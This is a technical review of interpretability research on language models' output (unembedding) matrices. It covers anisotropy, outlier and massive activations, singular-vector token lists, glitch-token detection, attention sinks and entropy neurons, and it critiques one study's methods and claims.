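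This frequency component helps with prediction because common tokens are the best guess when the context gives few clues. It gets in the way when hidden states are used for other purposes, such as text embeddings, which are vectors that represent whole passages so that a search engine can compare them. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings*, took these vectors from the last layer of language models and multiplied them by W to see which tokens they favored. For a passage about interpreting GPT's activations, Llama-3.1-8B's vector favored "the", a comma, "a", a quotation mark, "in" and "that".

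To find where this tendency lies in the spectrum, Wu and colleagues computed the state whose logits best match log token frequencies in a large text collection. They removed one singular direction of the raw matrix at a time and measured how much the logits of the 100 most frequent tokens changed. The directions at both ends of the spectrum had the largest effects. The result at the top end is ambiguous, because a uniform shift would also change those logits. Rare tokens were less sensitive, but a uniform shift would also look smaller for them, because the measure divides each change by the size of the original logits and rare tokens have log frequencies further from zero.

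EmbedFilter corrects the text vectors by removing their components along the directions with the largest and smallest singular values. After this correction, the six top tokens for Llama's vector included "activations" and "representations". On a benchmark of 49 datasets, keeping half the directions raised the average score of Qwen2.5-0.5B from 46.03 to 52.55 with one prompting method and from 50.07 to 54.57 with another. Scores for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B rose by 1.7 to 4.2 points. Keeping a random half of the coordinates instead lowered Qwen's score slightly, so the gain does not come from shorter vectors.

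Deleting only the half of the directions with the largest singular values lowered Qwen's score from 50.07 to 47.53, while deleting only the half with the smallest raised it to 53.19. The top half evidently carries much of the meaning that a search engine needs, and much of the unwanted frequency information is in the bottom half. EmbedFilter also beat whitening (54.57 against 53.04), an older correction that uses example texts to rescale the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction.

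### Coordinates that dominate similarity

Hidden states can be even more uneven, with a single coordinate outweighing all the others. Suppose two hidden states have 768 coordinates each. The same coordinate is 100 in both, and the other 767 are independently and randomly 1 or −1. The products of the random coordinates mostly cancel, so the dot product is about 10,000, while each squared length is 10,767. The cosine similarity is therefore about 0.93, even though 767 of the 768 coordinates are unrelated.

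Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found real cases like this and named such coordinates rogue dimensions. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per coordinate, uⱼvⱼ/(‖u‖‖v‖), so they could compute each coordinate's share, using 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia text. In the final layer of GPT-2, the average similarity was 0.885, and three of the 768 coordinates accounted for 97% of it. In one layer of XLNet, another early transformer, a single coordinate accounted for 99.6%.

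A large but constant coordinate would raise all the similarities without changing which pairs are most similar. Timkey and van Schijndel therefore also removed the top coordinates and checked how well the new similarities predicted the original ones. They found that one to five coordinates largely determined which tokens looked similar. In the second-to-last layer of BERT, a model that fills in masked words, the similarities computed without the top coordinate explained only 4.6% of the variance in the original ones. In the final layer of GPT-2, the similarities computed without the top three explained 23%.

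When the researchers set individual coordinates of the final layer to zero in GPT-2 and XLNet, the ones that dominated cosine similarity barely changed the predicted distributions. The mismatch was milder in BERT. It can arise because coordinate j contributes hⱼcⱼ to the logits, where cⱼ is column j of W. If the entries of cⱼ are tiny or nearly equal, even an enormous hⱼ has little effect on the probabilities.

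Standardization corrects the similarities by subtracting each coordinate's average and dividing by its standard deviation. This brought cosine similarity closer to human judgments of word similarity in almost every layer of all four models. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, subtracting the average alone was not enough, because the rogue dimensions also varied far more than the others.

### What happens when they are disabled

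Earlier the same year, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) had reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *BERT Busters*. They searched for coordinates with extreme gains and shifts in the normalization at the end of each layer and found two in BERT-base. Setting the gain and shift of both coordinates to zero in all 12 layers, which changes 48 of about 110 million parameters, raised the model's loss on masked words from 2.30 to 4.53. In RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT, the same procedure raised the loss from 1.99 to 7.85, while disabling two random coordinates raised it only to 2.00.

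The two studies intervened in different places, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Timkey and van Schijndel changed one layer at a time, and their clearest null results come from the final layer, after which only the output step remains. Kovaleva and colleagues, who saw a similar drop in GPT-2, disabled a coordinate in every layer, so each layer passed a damaged state on to the next.

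Task-specific training also repaired most of the damage. When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled the two coordinates after training BERT for a specific task, accuracy on a test of logical inference between sentences fell by 27.9 points. It fell by only 1.4 points when they disabled the coordinates before that training, and no task lost more than 2.9 points. The training evidently moved the coordinates' function elsewhere, so a coordinate can be essential to a finished model even if other parts of the model could learn to do its job.

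*Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) linked these outlier coordinates to token frequency. In BERT and RoBERTa, the size of the outliers correlated with how often the input token occurred in the training data. Models of protein sequences and audio, with vocabularies of only 30 to 40 units, had no such outliers. An image model did, so skewed token frequencies can't be the only cause. With the outliers disabled, BERT predicted common tokens more often and rare ones less.

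Later work on current language models found the reverse. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, examined the last layer of eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if its typical absolute value over 50,000 Wikipedia passages was among the top 1% of all values in the layer. Each model had between 4 and 38 outliers. Setting Pythia-12B's 36 outliers to zero lowered its next-token accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3% and raised the number of different tokens it predicted from 7,504 to 11,116. With only those 36 coordinates left, it predicted 195 different tokens, most often "the".

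Macocco and colleagues suggest that the difference from BERT may come from the type of model and the definition of an outlier. Disabling coordinates throughout BERT also degrades everything it computes, and a badly damaged model may default to predicting common words.

In one analysis of Pythia-12B, the 36 outlier coordinates added about as much to the logits of "the" and a few similar common tokens as the other 5,084 coordinates combined. The outliers still raised the logit of "the" when the model correctly predicted "States", but the other coordinates raised the logit of "States" by more. The outliers thus work like a constant term that favors frequent tokens. If hⱼ is nearly the same in every context, then hⱼcⱼ adds nearly the same list of numbers to the logits each time.

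Gao and colleagues argue that LayerNorm's shift makes this kind of fixed adjustment possible. Consistent with this, 20 of the 36 outliers in Pythia-12B have an extreme shift in the final normalization. Llama-3-8B has no shift, and its large values seem to come from the last layer's weights. The mechanism is common but not universal. Disabling the outliers lowered accuracy by less than half a point in OPT-13B and Gemma-9B. In Stable-12B, it lowered accuracy by 19 points but made the predictions less varied.

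The outliers develop early in training. After 500 steps, Pythia-12B already overpredicted words like "the" and "and" but had only one outlier, and disabling it had no effect. By step 4,000 it had 38, and by step 16,000 disabling the outliers reduced accuracy by more than three points.

### Massive activations

Some extreme values occur at only a few positions in a text. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that LLaMA-2-7B has at most four such values, in coordinates 1415 and 2533. They appear at the first token and at the first period or line break. The largest is around 2,600, while the median value is 0.2.

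Sun and colleagues set these four numbers to zero in the layer where they first appear, and the model's perplexity went to infinity. When they set them to their average values instead, perplexity stayed at 5.47. The model depends on these values, but they hardly vary with the text. The same comparison would be informative for the last-layer outliers, because setting those to zero also removes a constant that the rest of the model relies on.

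Massive activations matter little for the structure of W. They shrink in the last few layers, and Macocco and colleagues found none in the last layer of the models they studied. They mainly affect attention, the step in which each position draws information from earlier ones, by directing it toward the positions where they occur. Sun and colleagues found 10 coordinates that are large across many tokens in LLaMA-2-7B and 25 in LLaMA-2-13B, and none of these contained a massive activation.

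In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a single coordinate in the input to one feed-forward layer of each model controls whether massive activations appear. Once this coordinate passes a threshold, the layer's output reduces to a mixture of a few columns of its last weight matrix, and these columns already have the extreme shape. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that massive activations in Gemma-3 exceeded the largest number that the 16-bit format float16 can hold, which produced infinities.

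### When a coordinate is a singular direction

Rogue dimensions are defined by the hidden states and singular directions by W, so a coordinate can have huge values in every context and still have a short column in W. Most singular directions also mix many coordinates. Coordinate j is a singular direction only if its column is orthogonal to all the others, as in the four-token model.

The top singular direction can nearly coincide with a coordinate axis when one column is much longer than the rest. For example, if two columns have a cosine similarity of 0.5 and both have length 1, the top singular direction lies midway between the two coordinate axes, at 45 degrees to each. If one column instead has length 10, the top direction lies within 3 degrees of that column's axis.

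Folding the gain into W can create this situation by lengthening some columns. In Pythia-12B, 16 of the 36 last-layer outliers have extreme gains. The prepared matrix's top directions may therefore align more closely with these coordinates than the raw matrix's do. Skipping the centering has a similar effect if the average row is concentrated in a few coordinates.

Rogue dimensions also depend on the choice of axes. Rotating the normalized states and W together would not change any logit or cosine similarity. The singular directions would rotate with the space, but a rogue coordinate would spread over many coordinates and no longer stand out. Timkey and van Schijndel concluded that anisotropy comes from a few coordinates and is not a global property of the space. That is true in the model's own axes, but after a rotation the same anisotropy would involve almost every coordinate, although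 it would still lie along the same few directions.

### Is anisotropy built into transformers?

Rare tokens and Adam can't fully explain anisotropy, because it also appears in models without a large, skewed vocabulary. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, found that hidden states crowd together in character-level language models and in transformers for other kinds of data. An earlier paper, *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (2023), reported the same for speech and images and found that the crowding did not always come with a drift in the average hidden state. It also reported the effect in untrained transformer layers and proposed that attention itself produces it when focused sharply on a few positions. That experiment covered only untrained layers, so it can't show how training changes the effect.

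Machina and Mercer disagreed in their 2024 paper *Anisotropy is not inherent to transformers*. According to Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk's summary, the large Pythia models are more isotropic than similar models, and Machina and Mercer attribute this to the models' separate input and output matrices. If so, the architecture does not make strong anisotropy inevitable. But separate matrices can't fully remedy anisotropy in the rows of W, since the Pythia models that He and colleagues examined also have separate matrices. *Shrink the longest* (2025) describes the sources of anisotropy as still debated.

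Part of the dispute comes from differences between the measures. Average cosine similarity rises when the whole cloud of vectors moves away from the origin. IsoScore, a popular alternative, measures only how the vectors vary around their average, so a round cloud far from the origin counts as isotropic by IsoScore and highly anisotropic by cosine similarity. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) notes that a later version, IsoScore\*, depends only on how much the vectors vary along their main directions. Two models can therefore get the same score even if those directions are completely different. Someone planning to edit W needs to know which directions are involved, and a single score does not identify them.

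Several methods of removing anisotropy give large gains when comparing vectors, but the evidence that removing it improves text generation is weaker. *A Contrastive Framework for Neural Text Generation* (2022) attributed the dull, repetitive text of language models of the time to anisotropy, and reported much better text from a new training method. However, it paired this training with a new way of choosing tokens, so the full system's improvement can't be credited to isotropy alone. *Shrink the longest* argues that isotropy also helps models converge in training. In the billion-parameter runs with Coupled Adam, which are a more direct test for current language models, removing almost all of the shared shift changed the loss by less than 1% in either direction.

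## Reading singular vectors as lists of tokens

Someone who wants to weaken a singular direction first needs to know what it controls. The simplest way to find out is to sort the vocabulary by each token's value in the direction's token pattern and read the tokens at the top. In the four-token model, cup and glass are at the top of the first pattern, which suggests the label "drinking vessels".

Miyashita applied this procedure to GPT-OSS-120B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. For each model, the code decomposed the raw matrix and listed the 20 tokens with the highest entries in each of the first 30 token patterns. Miyashita then scored each list by the average cosine similarity between pairs of its tokens' rows. A list containing only "cup" and "glass" would score 0.95. A high score means that the same hidden states tend to raise the logits of all the listed tokens.

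| Model | Largest singular value | Ratio of largest to second | Average list score | Tokens in the highest-scoring lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21.76 | 1.90 | 0.14 | Punctuation and words like "the" |
| Gemma-2-2B | 409.66 | 3.82 | 0.39 | English words in old spelling |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 135.43 | 5.92 | 0.25 | Korean characters |

In GPT-OSS-120B, the first list contains punctuation and words such as "in", "and" and "the", so it probably reflects token frequency. Miyashita labels a later list, with INTERNAL, VALID and REQUIRED, as formal specification vocabulary, and another, with Colours, Batteries and Ages, as category nouns. Spelling is a simpler explanation for many of these lists. Some consist of an underscore and a letter or two, some of a hyphen and a capitalized word, and one of unrelated plurals such as pizzas, scooters and casinos. A model has to predict the right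 form of a word as well as the right meaning, so it makes sense that some directions in W favor one form over another. So someone who weakened the INTERNAL and VALID direction to reduce talk of specifications might mostly reduce text in capitals.

Other labels are even looser. Miyashita interprets a list that includes "auditor", "imperson", "Avatar" and "sabot" as being about authority and its subversion. Twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 201,088 will often suggest some theme, and Miyashita doesn't test the labels against the model's output.

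Gemma-2-2B's most coherent lists contain English words spelled with the long s found in old books, such as "myſelf" and "itſelf". Others contain French plural adjectives, closing brackets from program code, or adverbs like "ironically" and "inevitably". In Qwen2.5-1.5B, at least four lists consist mainly of Korean characters, and most of the rest mix languages and subjects. Miyashita also reports that several of Qwen's lists contain words too inappropriate to publish.

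Miyashita attributes the differences between the models to the text that each company chose for training. But the models also differ greatly in size, and Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B use one matrix for both input and output, whereas GPT-OSS-120B uses two. A shared matrix still mostly reflects its role in prediction, but sharing could explain part of the contrast with GPT-OSS-120B. Three models are too few to separate this effect from that of the training data.

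### One end of an uncentered pattern

Miyashita's code lists only the highest entries of each pattern. The sign of a pattern is arbitrary, so the numerical routine determines which end is listed. If it had returned the first pattern of the four-token model as (−½, −½, ½, ½), the list would contain table and zebra, and the direction would seem to be about something else. Moving the state along a direction raises the logits of the tokens at one end and lowers those at the other, so each list omits half of the effect.

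Listing the tokens at only one end of a singular vector can leave out useful information. In 2022, interpretability researchers listed the tokens at both ends for matrices inside GPT-2 medium. The two ends often covered different aspects of one subject. Sometimes they were opposites. For example, one direction in an attention head had words about fire at one end and words about ice at the other.

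Reading one end is even less reliable when the matrix is uncentered. In the nearly flat first pattern of the uncentered four-token matrix, cup has the highest entry, but glass has it if the routine reverses the sign. The first patterns of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B may well be nearly flat too, since their first singular values are large. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024), a study of tokens that models have barely learned, points out that Gemma's rows are very similar to each other.

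Miyashita also leaves the gain out of the matrix. Including it could change which directions rank among the first 30, and so which token lists a reader sees.

### Glitch tokens

The long-s words show how easily a list can mislead. *Fishing for Magikarp* classifies Gemma's long-s tokens as under-trained, meaning that they appeared rarely or never in its training text, but Miyashita infers from them that this text included a large volume of digitized old books. Developers often build the vocabulary from one collection of text and train the model on another, so a string that is common in the first can get a token even if it is rare in the second. Training then gives the token's row little beyond the updates that all rare tokens receive, so such rows end up pointing the same way and a list of them gets a high score.

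This also explains why long-s words fill the first, fifth and sixth lists. Tokens with nearly identical rows have nearly identical entries in every pattern, so if those entries are extreme in several patterns, the same words appear in each list.

Under-trained tokens can become glitch tokens, which make a model behave erratically when they appear in its input. Rumbelow and Watkins drew attention to them in 2023 with examples that GPT-2 and GPT-3 could not repeat correctly, most famously "SolidGoldMagikarp". *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports that many of the 141 glitch tokens Rumbelow and Watkins identified never occur in OpenWebText, a public collection of web text.

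Miyashita proposes finding such tokens from W alone, using the score

s(t) = σ₁|u₁(t)| + σ₂|u₂(t)| + … + σ_d|u_d(t)|,

where uᵢ(t) is token t's entry in pattern uᵢ. Miyashita interprets a low score as a sign that the token's row lies along directions with small singular values. The algebra doesn't support this. Since Wvᵢ = σᵢuᵢ, each product σᵢuᵢ(t) is just wₜ · vᵢ, so

s(t) = |wₜ · v₁| + |wₜ · v₂| + … + |wₜ · v_d|.

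The singular values no longer appear in the expression, which is now the sum of the absolute values of the row's coordinates along the singular directions. This sum ranges from the row's length, when the row lies along a single singular direction, to √d times that length, when the row spreads evenly over all of them.

The fifth token from the earlier example, mug, has the row (1, 0, 0), and adding it leaves the singular directions on the coordinate axes. Cup and glass score 3.5, table and zebra score 4, and mug scores 1. Mug scores low because its row is short, even though the row lies entirely along the strongest direction. Under Miyashita's interpretation, the low score would mean that the row avoids that direction.

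Miyashita flags every token whose score is more than two standard deviations below the average. If the scores followed a bell curve, this rule would flag 2.3% of the vocabulary of any model, with or without glitch tokens. It flagged 2.17% in Gemma-2-2B, 3.87% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 4.88% in GPT-OSS-120B.

In GPT-OSS-120B, reserved entries that decode to empty strings score lowest. Chinese gambling and lottery spam and 植物百科通, a well-known glitch token, score slightly higher. OpenAI's *gpt-oss* model card describes the tokenizer as an extension of the one for GPT-4o, so the spam may have been common in the text used to build the older tokenizer but rare in the newer model's training data. In Gemma-2-2B, the lowest-scoring tokens are mostly single ASCII characters, control characters and copies of the symbol for unreadable text. Miyashita doesn't mention the long-s words among them.

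Glitch tokens do not have short rows in every model. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* reports that many of the tokens with the longest rows in GPT-2 are rare ones, including glitch tokens. A score that rises with row length would rank these among the healthiest tokens. Rare tokens also tended to have longer rows in the models that Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trained with ordinary Adam.

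Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every training step, has the opposite effect. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* took very short embedding rows as a sign that their tokens never occurred in training. A commenter objected that many factors affect row length and that the explanation assumes a particular form of weight decay and separate input and output matrices. The matrices are separate in gpt-oss, but the form of weight decay is harder for outsiders to check.

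*Fishing for Magikarp* uses different tests for models with separate and shared matrices. When the matrices are separate, it looks for short input rows, because training updates an input row only when its token appears in the input. When they are shared, each prediction during training updates every row, so the test compares directions instead. It averages the rows of tokens known to be unused and looks for rows that point in a similar direction. *MUTANT* (2025), a recipe for building multilingual tokenizers, follows the same approach but creates its own reference by adding dummy tokens that never occur in the training text. Comparing directions makes more sense than comparing lengths if the rows of rare tokens all drift the same way.

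Newer detectors also use the model's internal activity or its predictions. *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025) describes three of them. GlitchHunter builds a graph of token embeddings and searches it for clusters of likely glitch tokens. GlitchProber looks for unusual attention patterns and unusual values in the middle layers. GlitchMiner uses gradients to search for tokens that make the model's next-token prediction most uncertain. *GlitchPatch* (2026) aims to repair glitch tokens without changing the model, by splitting the affected text into tokens differently. Miyashita's score takes less compute than any method that has to run the model, but Miyashita hasn't yet measured its accuracy on labeled glitch tokens. A quicker check would be to compute the row lengths directly, without the decomposition.

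The long-s words also weaken Miyashita's warning about Qwen2.5-1.5B. Miyashita argues that the withheld words must have been frequent in the training text because they appear in patterns with large singular values. In Gemma, under-trained words appear in the top patterns, so a high position is not evidence of frequency. Anyone can rerun the code on Qwen's public weights, but only researchers who ask Miyashita for the lists can tell which words the warning refers to. Every token has a row in W and every pattern has a top 20, so an offensive word on one of these lists shows that the tokenizer includes it, but not that the model is likely to write it.

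### Does a stepped spectrum make a model easy to control?

Miyashita's most practical claim is that Gemma-2-2B's output should be easy to control. The first singular value is 409.66, and Miyashita sees three groups after it, from 107 to 74, from 61 to 44 and from 41 to 32. Miyashita concludes that changing a few dominant directions is enough to steer the model's vocabulary, but the study reports no experiment in which anyone changed a direction and looked at the output. Miyashita also speculates that Google designed its training to produce this structure, but stresses that there is no evidence for this.

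The steps between groups are hard to see in the singular values. The value falls by 6% between the second group and the third, from 44.36 to 41.55, but by 19% within the first group, from 92.54 to 74.52. Miyashita denies in the text that the values follow a power law, but describes them as following one in the plot's caption.

Miyashita's figures also make it possible to check how dominant the top directions are. The squared singular values add up to the squared lengths of all the rows, and a row's squared length is at least its squared glitch score divided by d. Gemma's glitch scores have an average of 58.58 and a standard deviation of 7.32, so the total is at least

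256,000 × (58.58² + 7.32²) / 2,304 ≈ 387,000.

The first direction contributes 409.66², or about 168,000, to the sum of squared singular values. If this comes mainly from a component that all the rows share, it mostly shifts all the logits by the same amount and so has little effect on the probabilities. The next 19 directions together contribute about 55,000, which is at most a quarter of what remains, and the other 2,284 directions contribute the rest. Singular values also don't depend on the hidden states, so real hidden states might hardly vary even along a dominant direction.

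The same calculation gives a baseline for the list scores. When rows have similar lengths, the average cosine similarity between two random tokens can't be much higher than the first direction's share of the total. That share is at most 0.43 in Gemma-2-2B, 0.21 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.06 in GPT-OSS-120B. The average list scores follow the same order, at 0.39, 0.25 and 0.14. Much of Gemma's apparent coherence could therefore come from the shared component, although this can't explain the scores of almost 0.9 for the long-s lists. Scores for lists of random tokens would show whether it does, but Miyashita doesn't report any.

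### Directions that blend into each other

A token list can change completely even if W hardly changes. Suppose two directions have the same singular value σ, so that together they contribute σ(u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ) to W. Now rotate the directions by any angle θ:

v₁′ = cos θ · v₁ + sin θ · v₂, v₂′ = −sin θ · v₁ + cos θ · v₂.

When two singular values both equal σ, rotating the pair u₁, u₂ and the pair v₁, v₂ by the same angle θ leaves the matrix σ(u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ) unchanged. The decomposition therefore fixes the plane that the two directions span, but not the directions within it. Each value of θ gives its own pair of token lists, and all of these pairs are equally correct.

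When two singular values are close but not equal, their directions are unique, but a small change to the matrix can rotate them a lot. In GPT-OSS-120B, the 14th and 15th singular values are 5.42 and 5.40. One of their token lists contains Spanish field names from program code, such as ".usuario" and ".estado", and the other contains plurals such as "centres" and "knots". Adding 0.02(u₁₄v₁₅ᵀ + u₁₅v₁₄ᵀ) to W would change each logit by at most 0.02 for a state of length 1. But it would rotate both directions by about 32 degrees, so each new pattern would be a mixture of the two old ones.

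This matters for Miyashita's comparison of models before and after post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions. In Gemma-2-2B the lists stayed the same, and their scores changed by less than 0.003. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, several lists of brackets and punctuation turned into lists of Turkish, Korean and English words, and Miyashita concludes that post-training reorganized the matrix. (GPT-OSS-120B has no public base version to compare.)

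Qwen's second through twentieth singular values fall only from 22.88 to 14.31, about 0.5 per step, so a modest change to W could mix neighboring directions or swap their order. Reversing a direction's sign would also replace every token on its list. Either may have happened to Qwen's second list, which changed from brackets to words in several languages while its score fell from 0.33 to 0.23. Comparing both ends of each pattern and the subspaces spanned by groups of directions would show how much of the change is real.

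The withheld words appeared in Qwen's lists both before and after post-training. Miyashita cites the Davis–Kahan theorem to explain why such structure persists. Under this theorem, a small change to a matrix rotates its dominant directions only slightly. But the limit on the rotation depends on the size of the change relative to the gap between singular values. The guarantee is therefore strong for Qwen's first direction, whose singular value is much larger than the rest, and much weaker for the directions after it, whose singular values are close together.

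The problem is smaller when someone edits a whole group of neighboring directions, because removing them all gives the same result however they mix within the group. Only mixing with directions outside the group changes the result.

### When a singular direction matches a concept

A singular direction can be stable and have a readable list even if the model doesn't use it as a unit. In 2022, researchers decomposed matrices from GPT-2's attention heads and feed-forward layers, then used the unembedding matrix to turn each singular direction into a list of tokens. They labeled 960 directions by hand and later had GPT-3 label the directions in three sizes of GPT-2. GPT-3 found 70% to 80% of them interpretable, while random matrices gave lists with no theme. The human labelers found fewer interpretable directions further down the spectrum, but GPT-3's rate stayed about the same through the 30th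 direction.

The researchers also removed single directions from these inner matrices. After a prompt that called for the word "fire", removing the fire direction lowered that word's probability more than removing other directions did. But removing one direction rarely changed the model's overall behavior, apparently because many layers do similar work.

One commenter pointed out that latent semantic analysis, an old search technique, also produces readable lists without a language model. It decomposes a table of how often each word occurs in each document. Readable lists may therefore show only that related words occur in similar contexts. Another commenter noted that a singular value decomposition can't return more directions than the matrix has dimensions. If a model with 768 dimensions represents 10,000 concepts along slightly overlapping directions, most of those directions can't be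 singular directions.

Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, worked out when a match should occur. They studied the matrix that an attention head uses to compare two positions in a text. They assumed that each hidden state is a sum of feature vectors, one for each concept present, and that the head should attend only when feature x is present at one position and feature y at the other. They proved that the trained matrix then has a single nonzero singular value, with singular vectors proportional to

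A⁻¹x and B⁻¹y.

Here A is the sum of ffᵀ over all the features f that can occur at the first position, and B is the same sum for the second. If the features are spread evenly in all directions, A is a multiple of the identity matrix and the singular vector points along x. If the features are clustered, the singular vector tilts away from x. For example, if x is (1, 0) and the only other feature is (1, 1)/√2, the singular vector is (1, −1)/√2, which is 45 degrees from x. This vector is perpendicular to the other feature, so the head can detect x without responding to that feature.

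Singular vectors are perpendicular to each other, so several features can match them at once only if the features are nearly perpendicular too. In an artificial model with 100 features in 50 dimensions, training produced this arrangement by itself. The head needed 20 pairs of features, and all 40 features lined up with singular vectors. In another test, Franco and colleagues fixed the features and crowded them almost as much as in the most crowded layer of GPT-2. The average cosine similarity between features and singular vectors stayed above 0.75.

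In real models the true features are unknown, so the researchers tested a consequence of the theory. If singular vectors match features, a few of them should account for most of a head's attention to a particular position. In Pythia-160M, one to four singular vectors were typically enough for heads that help pick the right name to complete a sentence. When the researchers rotated the singular vectors at random and kept the singular values, a few vectors were no longer enough.

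These results don't carry over directly to W. The proof covers a head that detects one pair of features, whereas W scores every token in the vocabulary using far fewer dimensions than there are tokens. Its rows also crowd together, and Franco and colleagues warn that some singular vectors in real models may follow directions where many features crowd together instead of any single feature. The first singular vector of an uncentered W is probably an example.

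The size of a singular value is a poor guide to its direction's importance. In the Pythia heads, the directions with the smallest singular values often contributed the most to attention. Miyashita's lists for GPT-OSS-120B cover only 30 of its 2,880 directions, all among those with the largest singular values.

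## What the smallest singular directions do

The directions with the smallest singular values move the logits least. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) tested whether LLaMA-2 uses these directions to store information for later layers without disturbing the next prediction, and found that the model uses them mainly for attention instead. Later studies found that they also help regulate the model's confidence and choose between the most likely tokens.

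Attention takes place inside the layers, and the bottom band affects confidence largely through the final normalization. Both steps come before W, so an output edit that weakened the band would leave them intact. Such an edit could still affect the choice between likely tokens, which depends on how W itself treats the band's directions.

### Attention sinks

An attention head gives each position s, up to the current one, a weight aₛ. In simplified form, it then adds

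a₁Mx₁ + a₂Mx₂ + … ,

to the current hidden state, where xₛ is the hidden state at position s and M is a matrix that training has fixed. The weights must add up to 1 even if no position holds anything useful to this head. Models get around this by directing the surplus attention to a position where Mxₛ is very short, so that the head adds almost nothing. Researchers call such a position an attention sink. In LLaMA-2, it is usually the first position, which always holds the same marker for the start of a text.

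In LLaMA-2-13B, Cancedda traced the sink to the feed-forward part of one early layer, which writes a very long vector into the hidden state at the first position. This vector lies almost entirely in the bottom band and is probably the source of the massive activations at that position. It remains until the last few layers erase it.

To measure the band's importance, Cancedda divided the singular directions into twenty bands, with the gain folded into W but without centering. Cancedda then filtered some of the bands out of a layer's output or the hidden states, let the model finish its computation, and measured the loss on 405 English texts. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the actual next token. When Cancedda filtered the output of the feed-forward part that creates the sink, the loss stayed high until the filter let the bottom band through.

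That result could mean that the band carries information about the text, or only that the sink depends on it. To distinguish the two, Cancedda swapped the filtered part of each hidden state with the same part from another text, at the same layer and position, instead of deleting it. The hidden state at the first position is identical in every text, because it can't depend on later tokens, so the swap left the sink intact but gave every other position content from the wrong text. In this test, restoring the bottom band no longer produced a sharp drop in loss. The drop reappeared when Cancedda filtered only the first position.

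The model should then be able to lose other directions as long as it keeps the bottom band. When Cancedda removed the 25% of directions just above that band after layer 12 of LLaMA-2-13B, the loss rose only from 2.47 to 2.74. Perplexity rose from about 11.8 to 15.5, so the removed directions contributed to the model's predictions. But generated text stayed coherent with 10% to 20% of the directions removed in this way, at whichever layer Cancedda applied the filter. When a filter damaged the sink in early layers, the model often repeated "the" endlessly. Cancedda suggests that heads without a sink copy too much from earlier tokens.

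A few other tokens draw attention from many later positions. From about layer 13, their hidden states have an unusually large component in the bottom band, so they may be additional sinks. All these experiments used LLaMA-2 models before instruction tuning, and Cancedda notes that other models may form sinks differently or not need them.

Attention can't explain everything the band does. As Xu points out, Cancedda's results also show that removing the band after the last layer raises the loss more than removing a random subspace of the same size. No attention step follows the last layer, so this increase must come from the final normalization or from W.

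### Regulating confidence

A neuron in a feed-forward layer adds a fixed vector to the hidden state, multiplied by the neuron's activation. In the last layer of GPT-2 Small, a few neurons have unusually long vectors but hardly change the logits directly. Weight decay would normally shrink these vectors if they served no purpose. These neurons are called entropy neurons, and *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) investigates what they do. Entropy measures how widely a prediction spreads over the tokens, so it is high when the prediction is uncertain.

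GPT-2 Small has 768 singular directions, and the singular values drop to nearly zero at around the 755th. The entropy neurons write almost exclusively into the dozen or so directions after this drop. W almost ignores these directions, but the final normalization does not, because they add to the length of the hidden state. Wendler (2024), in *Confidence regulation using null-space of output embeddings*, shows the effect in one line. If r is the final hidden state and t is a vector with Wt = 0, then, leaving out the gain and the constant factor √d,

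W(r + t) / ‖r + t‖ = Wr / ‖r + t‖.

Adding t changes the logits only through the denominator. If this makes the state longer, all the logits shrink by the same factor, so the prediction becomes less confident but the order of the tokens stays the same.

Suppose the four-token model had a fourth coordinate that W ignored, and a neuron doubled the length of the final hidden state by writing to that coordinate. The logits would halve, to 1.55 for cup, 1.45 for glass and −1.5 for table and zebra. The probability of cup would fall from 55% to 50%, glass would stay at about 45%, and table and zebra would each rise from 0.1% to 2.4%.

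To test this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues set one neuron at a time to its average activation and measured the change in loss. They repeated the measurement with the normalization scale held at its original value, which leaves only the neuron's direct effect on the logits. For randomly chosen neurons, the two measurements were about the same. For entropy neurons, about 80% of the effect came through the scale in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA-2-7B and Phi-2, but only about 40% in Pythia and Gemma.

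Differences in training may explain part of this gap. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia-160M, one trained with dropout, which randomly sets some values to zero during training, and one without. The roughly ten smallest singular values of W were noticeably smaller in the dropout version, which would make it easier for neurons to change the scale without directly changing the logits. The researchers did not test whether dropout also produced more or stronger entropy neurons.

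The strongest entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small slightly raises the loss when the model's prediction is correct, but it prevents very large losses when the model is confident and wrong. In one text, it reduced the loss when the model wrongly predicted "otherapy" after "Mes". The neuron also responds to repetition. When a text contains the same 100 tokens twice, GPT-2 becomes very confident during the second copy. Capping the neuron's activation at its average from the first copy reduced the entropy during the second by up to 70%. In natural text with shorter repetitions, the reduction was up to 20%.

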